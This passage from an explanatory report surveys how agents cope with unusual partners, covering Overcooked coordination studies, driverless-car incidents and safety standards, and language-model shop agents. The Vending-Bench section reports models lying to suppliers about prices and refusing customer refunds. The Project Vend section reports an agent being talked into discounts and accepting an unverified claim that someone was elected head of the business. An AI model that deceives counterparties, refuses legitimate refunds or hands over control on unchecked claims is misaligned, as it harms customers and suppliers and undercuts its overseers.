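Kang and colleagues vary the training partners by taking points from a partner whenever the game comes close to a randomly chosen situation, such as a cook standing in a particular passage. The partner is given the situation to avoid and learns to make soup some other way. The main agent isn't given this information, and it practices partly with these partners and partly with its own copies. The table shows average points when two separately trained agents of the same type work together. For comparison, it also shows how self-play agents score with their own copies.

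| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play, cross-play | Fictitious co-play, cross-play | Detour training, cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 160 |

Kang's team tuned its own method for each environment, which may have widened its lead. But 40 human participants also scored highest with that method in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery with it.

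Forbidding a situation that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, produces a training partner that can hardly cook. The software therefore learns to forbid such situations less often, which makes the least useful partners rare. When Kang's team removed this filter, the cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119. The best results came from partners that were different but still useful.

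### New partners in new kitchens

The agents described so far trained in the same kitchens where they later worked. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a self-play agent that trained across a huge number of computer-generated kitchens instead, so it couldn't rely on habits that suit only one layout. It cooperated better with people than agents trained with a varied population of partners in one kitchen.

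However, training in varied kitchens doesn't completely remove conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simple task where two players must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, the agent trained only on varied layouts scored about half as much as an agent also trained with varied partners.

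Their method extends fictitious co-play. The researchers first train several partners by self-play across many generated kitchens, and save early, middle and late versions of each. They freeze these partners and train a new agent, pairing it with a random partner in a random kitchen each time. The new agent must also predict what the game will look like one timestep later. It can't do this well without anticipating its partner's move, so the task pushes it to learn about its partner. Cross-play scores dropped clearly when the team removed the prediction task.

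In the human study, 73 people each played in one of two kitchens, with one 200-timestep game alongside each of six agents. Teams with the new agent scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five agents had. Participants also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way.

Zhang's team shows how the agent adjusts to a weak partner when it is holding an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion, and a pot farther away contains two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot and leave the last onion to the partner. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the other pot and completes that soup itself. The agent doesn't need to know why its partner is unreliable to do this. But the researchers found that its internal representation reflects a partner's general skill more than any specific intention,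 and they expect its performance to depend on how varied its training partners and kitchens were.

### A partner who changes halfway

A confused partner may catch on, and a playful one may get bored and start cooking. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that keeps revising its guess about what kind of partner it has:

1. Record games among a varied population of agents, and train a network to summarize each agent's style and predict its next actions.
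2. Group similar styles into clusters. In one kitchen, 11 clusters worked best.
3. Train the cooperating agent with simulated partners from one cluster at a time, and tell it which cluster each partner comes from.
4. In a real game, use every cluster to predict the partner's next action. Give more weight to clusters that predict well, and respond to the one with the most weight.

After each update, TALENTS also applies a rule called *fixed share*:

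new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/K

Here K is the number of clusters and α is 0.4. With 11 clusters, no weight can fall below 0.4/11, or just under 4 percent, so a style the agent has dismissed can quickly regain the highest weight. Without this rule, evidence keeps accumulating, and after 1,200 timesteps with one kind of partner, the agent might need about as many with a different kind to switch its estimate.

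The researchers tested this by swapping the partner for one with different habits halfway through a 2,400-timestep game. The version without fixed share didn't recognize the change and earned less in the second half. It had the same fault as the distrustful cook described earlier, who never relies on a partner again after a long absence.

Both partners in the swap test were simulated, and the researchers created their habits by rewarding or penalizing particular jobs, such as washing plates. The test shows that the agent can follow a change from one work style to another, but not how it would treat a person who blocks a doorway for two minutes and then starts cooking. In a separate study of 119 people, TALENTS achieved higher team scores than two other agents, but nobody swapped partners during those games.

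TALENTS did worse than a simpler agent in Forced Coordination, the kitchen where neither cook can serve soup alone. With one set of training partners, it averaged 57 points, while the simpler agent averaged 79. The researchers think this happened because TALENTS spent much of its training with ineffective partners, and in that kitchen an agent scores almost nothing when its partner fails. Practice with bad partners can therefore make an agent worse at tasks that require two competent players.

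### How odd were these partners?

Most participants in these studies were trying to make soup. Strouse's team paid them ten cents per dish, and *CooT* (2025), another Overcooked study, told players to serve as many orders as they could. The TALENTS team offered a performance bonus and filtered out games with inactive players. This filtering makes sense for comparing how well agents cooperate, but it excludes partners who stand still.

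The most relevant evidence is in an appendix to Carroll's study. In many games, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these players, knowing their partner was an AI, were probing for where it would break. They excluded these games from the main analysis, removing 41 of roughly 300, though that count seems to include some broken recordings. When they included the uncooperative games, the human-aware agent's lead over self-play just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = .06), but its lead over the population agent remained significant.

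This result doesn't show that the human-aware agent handled probing badly. A person who refuses to cook lowers any agent's score, and the extra variation makes a real difference between agents harder to detect. A fairer test would compare the agents' scores in the uncooperative games alone, and perhaps also compare those scores with what one cook could earn without help.

Average scores can also favor the wrong agent. Suppose one partner in 20 is odd. Agent A scores 200 points with ordinary partners and 0 with odd ones, for an average of 190. Agent B scores 195 with ordinary partners and 80 with odd ones, for an average of about 189. A study that reported only averages would rank A slightly higher, even though A is useless to every odd partner.

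These studies show that ordinary people can be strange to an agent. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely moved compared with agents, so a normal human pace was already unlike what self-play agents had seen in training. Much of the improvement since 2019 is probably that agents handle ordinary human behavior better. The tests with untrained partners involve stranger behavior, because those partners are close to useless. But the fictitious co-play agent had practiced with other untrained partners, and an untrained partner's random movements don't much resemble those of a person who blocks the agent on purpose. Knott and colleagues' tests of specific odd situations come closer, as does Lauffer and colleagues' training against partners that look for weaknesses without sabotaging the task.

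How much an idle partner hurts the team also depends on the scoring. *DPMT* (2025), which concerns a language-model agent for real-time play with people, uses kitchens where the team might earn 15 points for a served dish and lose 5 for a missed one. Missed orders there subtract points that the agent has earned, so an idle partner can do more harm than slowing the team down.

A team's score doesn't show who adjusted to whom, either. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played with an AI partner tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, with no visible change in team performance. Carroll's participants learned to keep out of a stubborn agent's path. An agent that relies on people adjusting to it may get a respectable score with cooperative adults but fail with a newcomer who is too confused to notice the pattern, or with someone who has noticed it and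 blocks the agent for fun.

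## What have driverless cars done when others behaved strangely?

Unlike researchers, who can leave uncooperative players out of a study, driverless cars have to share the road with everyone, including people who are drunk, angry, lost or curious to see what the car will do. The known cases come from accident investigations, news reports and the companies' own accounts. These sources favor dramatic failures, so they can't show how often driverless cars handle strange behavior well, but they are more useful for working out what went wrong. In some cases, the software mispredicted what someone would do. In others, it interpreted the scene well enough to avoid a collision but had no acceptable way to continue.

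### Wrong predictions in Tempe and Phoenix

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," as Fortune (2019) reported.

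The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, before she had entered the car's lane. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the board's finding that the system tracked her until the crash without ever correctly classifying her as a pedestrian. Classification matters because a driving program has to estimate where each object will be a few seconds later, and that usually depends on what the object is. A vehicle in the next lane will probably stay in that lane, while a pedestrian may well walk across the road.

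With a correct prediction, 5.6 seconds would have been enough time to stop. A car at the road's speed limit of 45 miles per hour covers about 113 meters in that time. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at a moderate 4 m/s², it stops in about 61 meters.

Investigators used the word "jaywalking," which implies that Herzberg was breaking a traffic rule, so her crossing may not have been strictly permitted. But it was ordinary. The spot was 360 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and according to Streetsblog USA, pedestrians had crossed there before, so a driver who knew the road would have been ready for them.

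Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to catch the software's mistakes. That evening, the operator was looking down toward her phone for long periods. The NTSB listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of safeguards against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and noted that she was impaired.

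Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a much milder accident of this kind in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a backward-facing pickup at an angle across a traffic lane and the center turn lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a rider, and no one was hurt.

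Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the cars "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle" because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo doesn't describe the wrong prediction in detail, but the software plausibly relied too heavily on which way a vehicle faces, which is a good clue to where it will go unless it is being towed. The pickup kept its odd angle as it moved along the road, so its motion would have been better evidence.

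The second collision is more instructive because Waymo's cars ran the same software and so had the same weakness, and no information from the first collision reached the second car in time to help. Human drivers differ from one another, so one driver's misjudgment doesn't mean the next driver will repeat it. But shared software also has the advantage that the same fix can be installed in every car. Waymo began installing one on December 20 and had updated every car by January 12.

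Waymo calls the towing "improper" but doesn't say whether the tow driver broke the law. Either way, the car behind has to avoid the pickup.

### Trapped by traffic cones

In July 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel found that a traffic cone on the hood was enough to stop a robotaxi. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes the group's "Week of Cone," a protest before a state vote on letting Waymo and Cruise expand. The group told people to choose an empty car and place the cone gently. Cruise said the campaign had little effect on its fleet but warned that blocked cars could cause congestion.

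The protest's legal status is unclear because, although the instructions avoided damage, deliberately obstructing a vehicle on a public street can be an offense in itself. The technical problem was that the car had no way to remove the cone, whereas a human driver would get out and do it.

A more persistent case began in Denver in September 2026, when Waymo started offering rides there. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man who pulls his car in front of a Waymo, sets out cones to trap it, and throws eggs at it. Waymo's software treats the cones as marking an area the car must not enter. Police have linked him to more than 30 incidents, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). His motive is unknown, though his car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for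 Lyft, a Waymo competitor.

In November, a spokesman for the district attorney said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." This wasn't official permission, since the office was still collecting evidence of possible damage and planned to work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man egging Waymo's cars in Denver. In early December, Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reported that police still weren't sure they could charge him. For now, he is an example of someone plainly hostile who may be acting within the criminal law.

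The cars' sensors correctly detect the cones here too, but the cones falsely indicate that someone with authority has closed the road. In this respect, the trick resembles prompt injection. But a car can't just learn to ignore suspicious cones, because most cones protect a worker or mark a hole in the road. It would be safer for a remote employee to look at the scene and, if the road is clear, authorize the car to back up or go around. Even that would fail when the man's car and the cones leave no gap.

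The damage so far is small for Waymo, whose cars drive about 4 million miles a week across all its cities, according to Stumpf. A company representative put the total cost at about $2,000. But the man can repeat the trick as often as he likes, because the car responds the same way each time.

### People who stand in the way

Carscoops' *PSA* describes a September 2026 video in which a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stops. The man runs alongside it and steps into the street again, then tries twice more. The car stops every time, apparently even on the last attempt, when he stays at the side of the road.

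He was testing the car, and it responded correctly. Someone who trips into the road and someone who leaps into it for fun need the same emergency stop, and the car has no time to tell them apart. Motive matters only afterward, when the car has to decide how soon to drive on and whether to expect another jump. The man probably broke a traffic rule, since traffic codes commonly forbid stepping suddenly into the path of a vehicle, but Carscoops reports no police action. His test also forced the driver of a Jeep behind the Cybercab to change lanes to get past.

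Stopping works less well when the car has a passenger. Amina, a San Francisco rider, describes a 2024 incident in The Autopian's *Creepy Video Shows Men Block Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside*. A man stood in front of her car at a red light and asked for her phone number. He stepped away briefly, then returned with a companion, and the two blocked the car for several minutes while she shouted at them to leave.

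According to the article, a human driver might have reversed, changed lanes, steered around the men when they moved aside, or used the horn. None of these requires driving at anyone. The car did none of them and stayed where it was even after the men had gone. It began moving after Amina contacted Waymo's support staff. The long stop may have been unavoidable, but the failure to resume was a separate fault that a developer can fix without making the car less careful around pedestrians.

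SFist reports a more violent case from January 2026. A man punched the windows of a Waymo car and shouted at its three passengers for "giving money to a robot." They called support staff, who told them to stay inside and did not take control of the car. After six minutes the man moved far enough away, and the car drove off by itself. It recovered better than Amina's car, but two incidents are too few to show that Waymo had fixed the problem. SFist also says Waymo's driving has become somewhat more assertive over the years.

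The man's conduct was clearly not permitted behavior, and neither was that of five people on e-bikes in Los Angeles who surrounded a Waymo car and tried to open its doors. Amina's case is harder to classify, because asking a stranger for her number is lawful but holding her car in the road for several minutes may not be. In all these cases, the car's caution toward people outside left its rider exposed. The rider in Los Angeles still said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his wallet or phone.

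### Fifty orders for one street

Some odd behavior causes trouble only when many people do it at once. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) describes how Riley Walz organized 50 people to order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same moment. The cars crowded the street, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning.

Hong calls the prank of ordering 50 taxis a denial-of-service attack, which means flooding a service with so many requests that it can't serve its real customers. Each order looked ordinary, because the service invites people to request taxis. Hong mentions no charges, although organizing 50 orders as a prank may well breach the company's terms.

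No car could have detected the prank from its own order. A dispatcher monitoring the whole fleet could have detected that dozens of cars were heading for a dead-end street and held most of them back. It wouldn't have needed to know whether the cause was a prank or a large party, because the street had limited room either way.

### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A power failure later caused a similar jam unintentionally. It cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals along major roads. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to have them removed. The company suspended rides that evening and resumed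 on Sunday afternoon.

The cars did have a rule for dark signals. They treat them as four-way stops, as human drivers should. In Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The trouble came from an additional precaution:

1. At some dark signals, the car asks a remote employee to confirm that its plan is safe.
2. The employee doesn't steer the car, but looks at the situation and sends advice.
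3. The car waits for the answer before it proceeds.
4. During the blackout, so many cars asked at once that requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars has a 1 percent chance of needing advice from remote staff in any minute, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars run into difficulty independently, about 10 requests arrive in a typical minute and more than 20 arrive less than once in 500 minutes, so the staff seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

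Suppose a blackout raises the chance to 3 percent for every car at once. About 30 requests arrive in the first minute, and 10 of them go unanswered. The backlog grows a little more slowly as it lengthens, since waiting cars send no new requests. After ten minutes, about 85 cars are standing still, and the last one in the queue will wait more than four minutes. Tripling each car's chance of asking for help has increased the delay from almost nothing to several minutes.

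The congestion can also make itself worse. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free certain cars before others could move. A system that handles each request separately, in order of arrival, could miss this.

Experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the blackout had interrupted the cellular service connecting the cars to remote staff. Smith also considered whether the cars had rejected the advice they received or Waymo had managed the surge in requests badly. Waymo's explanation supports the last possibility, but it omits the number of requests and the length of the delays, so it doesn't rule out the others.

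Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was young, and says they worked during smaller outages. Its fix is to send the cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This makes sense because a human's confirmation adds very little information when signals are dark across a whole district and the utility has reported an outage. Confirmation is more useful when a single signal is dark, since that might have several explanations, including an error by the car, and asking for a second opinion takes little effort.

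The fix reduces the number of requests, which scales better than hiring more staff, but it only addresses power failures. An earthquake or flood could confuse every car at once for a different reason, and might cut off communication too. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its coordination with the city, which could help in those cases.

How a car waits also matters. Engineers classify a system as "level 4" if it can drive within its approved conditions without a human taking over, and "level 3" if it still depends on a human as a backup. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane until help arrives, in a way no human driver would, arguably belongs in level 3. A car that pulled over first would still be delayed, but it wouldn't block traffic.

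### What counts as foreseeable

Smith calls the blackout conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable." Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios, "This is not an edge case." Both comments assume that developers should prepare a car for some strange events and may leave out others, but it is hard to decide which.

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses part of this problem. IEEE's overview (2022) defines *reasonably foreseeable* as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence." The standard lists common traffic situations and, for each, the assumptions about other road users that a developer must take into account. When a car follows another vehicle, for example, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard the vehicle in front might brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions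 cover walking speed, reaction time, and how quickly the person might change direction.

Illegal behavior can still be foreseeable under this definition. The listed situations include pedestrians who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore someone else's right of way. Herzberg's crossing would easily count as foreseeable, since people were known to cross at that spot.

The overview writes the limits as symbols, and a companion review of 30 documents collects measurements that could supply their values. One study of jaywalkers at intersections gives an average speed of 1.8 m/s and a maximum of 4.6 m/s. Another entry in the review gives a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, close to the peak speed of the fastest sprinters. A car that assumed every pedestrian at the curb might run that fast would hardly move. The overview raises this problem when it discusses whether a driver should expect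 a pedestrian to suddenly jump sideways into the road, as the man with the Cybercab did.

The definition also implies that the list of foreseeable behavior has to change over time. In 2022, a developer could have argued that nobody traps cars with traffic cones. After the San Francisco campaign and more than 30 incidents in Denver, the rate of this behavior can be measured, and one determined person is responsible for much of it.

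But the standard would not have settled most of the cases described here. Its assumptions concern how road users move, so they don't cover the meaning of a misplaced cone, an unusual number of taxi orders or a queue of requests for advice. IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* adds that errors of perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope. That limit matters for the Tempe crash, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle may apply reasonable assumptions about vehicles and still hit her. In 2024 IEEE published guidance on applying the standard, and in 2025 it approved an amendment.

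### A safe following distance

*Responsibility-sensitive safety*, a model from the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, shows in more detail how assumptions about other people become rules for a car. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. They don't try to guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by highway traffic can't stop other cars from hitting it and could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

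They also argue that driving experience alone can't prove a car safe enough. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours. If society wants robots to be a thousand times safer, proving it would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the software would require starting again. They think simulation doesn't solve the problem, because proving a simulator realistic is just as hard. By Stumpf's count, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles by December 2026, less than 1 percent of the 30 billion needed. The Denver case adds another difficulty, because people can invent new tricks once they have learned how a car behaves.

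The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. They are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something others give, to be careful where visibility is poor, and to avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another. The first rule yields a minimum following distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

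If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula covers cases where the rear car accelerates at up to a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes suddenly at up to b_max.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. The rear car reacts in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². These values are illustrative:

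- At its initial speed, the rear car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 meters while reacting.
- Acceleration adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 meters and raises its speed to 16 m/s.
- Braking to a stop takes another 16² / (2 × 4) = 32 meters.
- The front car travels 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.06 meters before it stops.

The minimum distance is therefore 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 meters.

A car that has kept this distance can still get too close, for example when the car ahead slows down. It must then start braking within the reaction time, at 4 m/s² or more, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car in front, as long as that car stays within the assumed braking limit and doesn't reverse. This is because the gap was safe just before it became unsafe, and a safe gap includes enough room to finish braking.

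The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---:|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 15.0 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 39.8 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react | 51.2 m |

The row for a front car that stops instantly means assuming every vehicle ahead is already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic couldn't flow normally if everyone drove this way, so they want regulators to set the limits. There is some precedent for this. According to IEEE's overview, German rules allow a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

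The formula can also be used to calculate the consequences of a wrong assumption. Suppose the rear car stays 25.7 meters behind, a distance that assumes the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². The front car then stops in 11.25 meters. In the worst case the formula allows, the rear car still needs another 2.8 meters to stop when it hits the stationary car at about 17 km/h.

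### What the assumptions leave out

The proof applies only while other people stay within the limits. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the whole model has this restriction, since its proofs require every road user in a situation to satisfy certain constraints. The model does cover some odd behavior. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a separate formula for a vehicle that drives toward the car against the direction of its lane. The calculation also needs correct information about where everyone is and how they are moving, and their paper treats sensing errors as a separate problem.

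A larger gap concerns cars that are already stopped. If a stationary car is too close to something in front, the rule is that "it must not start driving." A robotaxi that waits forever behind a line of cones causes no collision and could fully satisfy the rule. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the model mainly sets conditions engineers can check, rather than describing how to drive. Mobileye wanted the model to permit useful driving, and the paper warns that excessive caution confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Sensible limits help prevent this in moving traffic, but they don't give a car a way past someone who has decided not to let it through.

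The model also calculates the car's limits relative to each other vehicle separately, then applies the strictest ones. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it means the model can't detect that 50 cars are about to fill a dead-end street, or that freeing one robotaxi would free five more.

### The United Nations rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The draft's central requirement was that a system be free of unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

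The rules are not yet in force everywhere they may apply. The forum worked on two texts because countries belong to two vehicle treaties. For the 1958 treaty, the United Nations (2026) sent governments draft Regulation 185 on July 30. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Members of the 1998 treaty, including the United States, have to bring the other text into their national rules, though NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

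Both texts require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and to monitor their cars after release, rather than relying mainly on a fixed driving test. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) quotes meeting records that describe this emphasis and mention an annex listing behaviors of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Monitoring suits strange behavior better than a fixed test because a company can't test in advance for a trick that nobody has tried.

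The draft also includes a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes the clearer guidance on this provision that Britain proposed in April 2026. Under the proposal, ordinary actions such as slowing for a light or waiting to turn would not count as violations, even though other drivers have to adjust. A car that stands in an intersection for several minutes waiting for advice would be much harder to defend as normal interaction, though no authority has yet applied the provision to such a case.

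Comparing the car with a careful human driver gives a clear answer for the blackout, because that driver would treat the dark signal as a four-way stop and go when it was their turn. The comparison is less helpful in Denver, because a careful driver who found a cone in front of the car would look around for roadworks, get out, and move it to the curb, and a driverless car can't get out to move a cone.

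## How do language-model agents handle strange customers, colleagues and fellow agents?

A language-model agent works through conversation, so anyone allowed to talk to it can try to talk it into something. An odd request may be a joke, a mistake, a test or a good idea, so the agent can't decide whether to agree from the oddness alone.

### A shop that sold tungsten cubes

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office. It ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers on the workplace chat service Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history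 was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, played the wholesaler.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. One jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others wanted cubes too, and Claudius began selling what it called "specialty metal items." Its instructions allowed it to stock unusual goods. Its mistake was quoting prices without researching them, so it sold cubes for less than it had paid. One large purchase of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

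Customers also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and others then used the codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the 25 percent staff discount because about 99 percent of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

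A discount like that can easily turn a profit into a loss. As an illustration, suppose the shop buys an item for $8 and lists it at $10. The shop makes a $200 profit on 100 sales at full price, but loses $47.50 if 99 of the 100 buyers pay $7.50 instead.

Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and wouldn't explain how to make harmful substances. But Anthropic speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant ordinary requests such as discounts.

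The table compares how unusual some of the requests were with how the shop should have answered them on business grounds. The second and third columns are this report's judgments, not Anthropic's.

| Request | Unusual? | Sensible answer | What Claudius did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten cube | Very | Sell it above cost | Sold it below cost |
| Dutch chocolate milk | Slightly | Look for a supplier | Quickly found two |
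| $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online | Very | Accept | Promised to keep it in mind |
| Staff discount | No | Refuse | Agreed repeatedly |

The only request in the table that Claudius should have refused was the most ordinary one, the discount. An agent that was wary of anything unusual would still have granted it, and would have turned away the customer with $100. Comparing the price with the cost would have given the right answer in each case.

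### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, check prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It also had software for tracking customers and orders. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses largely disappeared.

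One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a request for it. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. A separate agent that designed custom merchandise even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought to engrave them.

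Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash. How much each change contributed is hard to tell, because several were introduced together and employees were also getting tired of asking for deals.

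In another trick, a product engineer proposed a contract to buy a lot of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price moved. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and Cash canceled the plan. The request sounds like sensible purchasing to someone who doesn't know the law, so a check for strangeness would probably have missed it. A legal check before signing contracts might have caught it.

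In another case, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted to name the new manager "Big Dawg," and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After more prompting, it announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and the project's overseers had to step in. Even without knowing whether the claim was a joke, Claudius could have asked to see the votes and checked with the overseers before giving anyone control of the shop.

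Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

Newer models make money in simulated shops, but they don't always treat people well. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports tests from September 2026 in which each model started with $500 and had one simulated year to make as much money as it could. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35. Opus 5.5 also refused customer refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

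Because the test's aim was profit and the business was simulated, these results don't tell us how the models would respond to joking office workers. They do show why a shop's balance is a poor measure of how gracefully an agent handles customers, since an agent that turns away customers with fair complaints can look as successful as one that resists manipulation.

### Customers who ramble, lose patience or stop mid-sentence

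Most difficult customers aren't trying to trick anyone. Shim and colleagues, whose list of customer behaviors supplied some of the earlier examples, built a simulator for four of them:

- *Unavailable requests.* The simulator adds three requests that the agent's tools can't fulfill.
- *Tangents.* The customer makes remarks unrelated to the task and complains if the agent ignores them.
- *Impatience.* The customer may get angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long. Each new failure or delay makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
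- *Incomplete messages.* The customer writes very tersely or sends messages cut off partway.

The simulator tracks what the customer has told the agent and ensures that the agent eventually gets all the information it needs, so missing details can't explain a failure. The agent succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the correct one.

The table shows the percentage of 89 booking tasks that each agent completed, averaged over four attempts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

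| Model | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |

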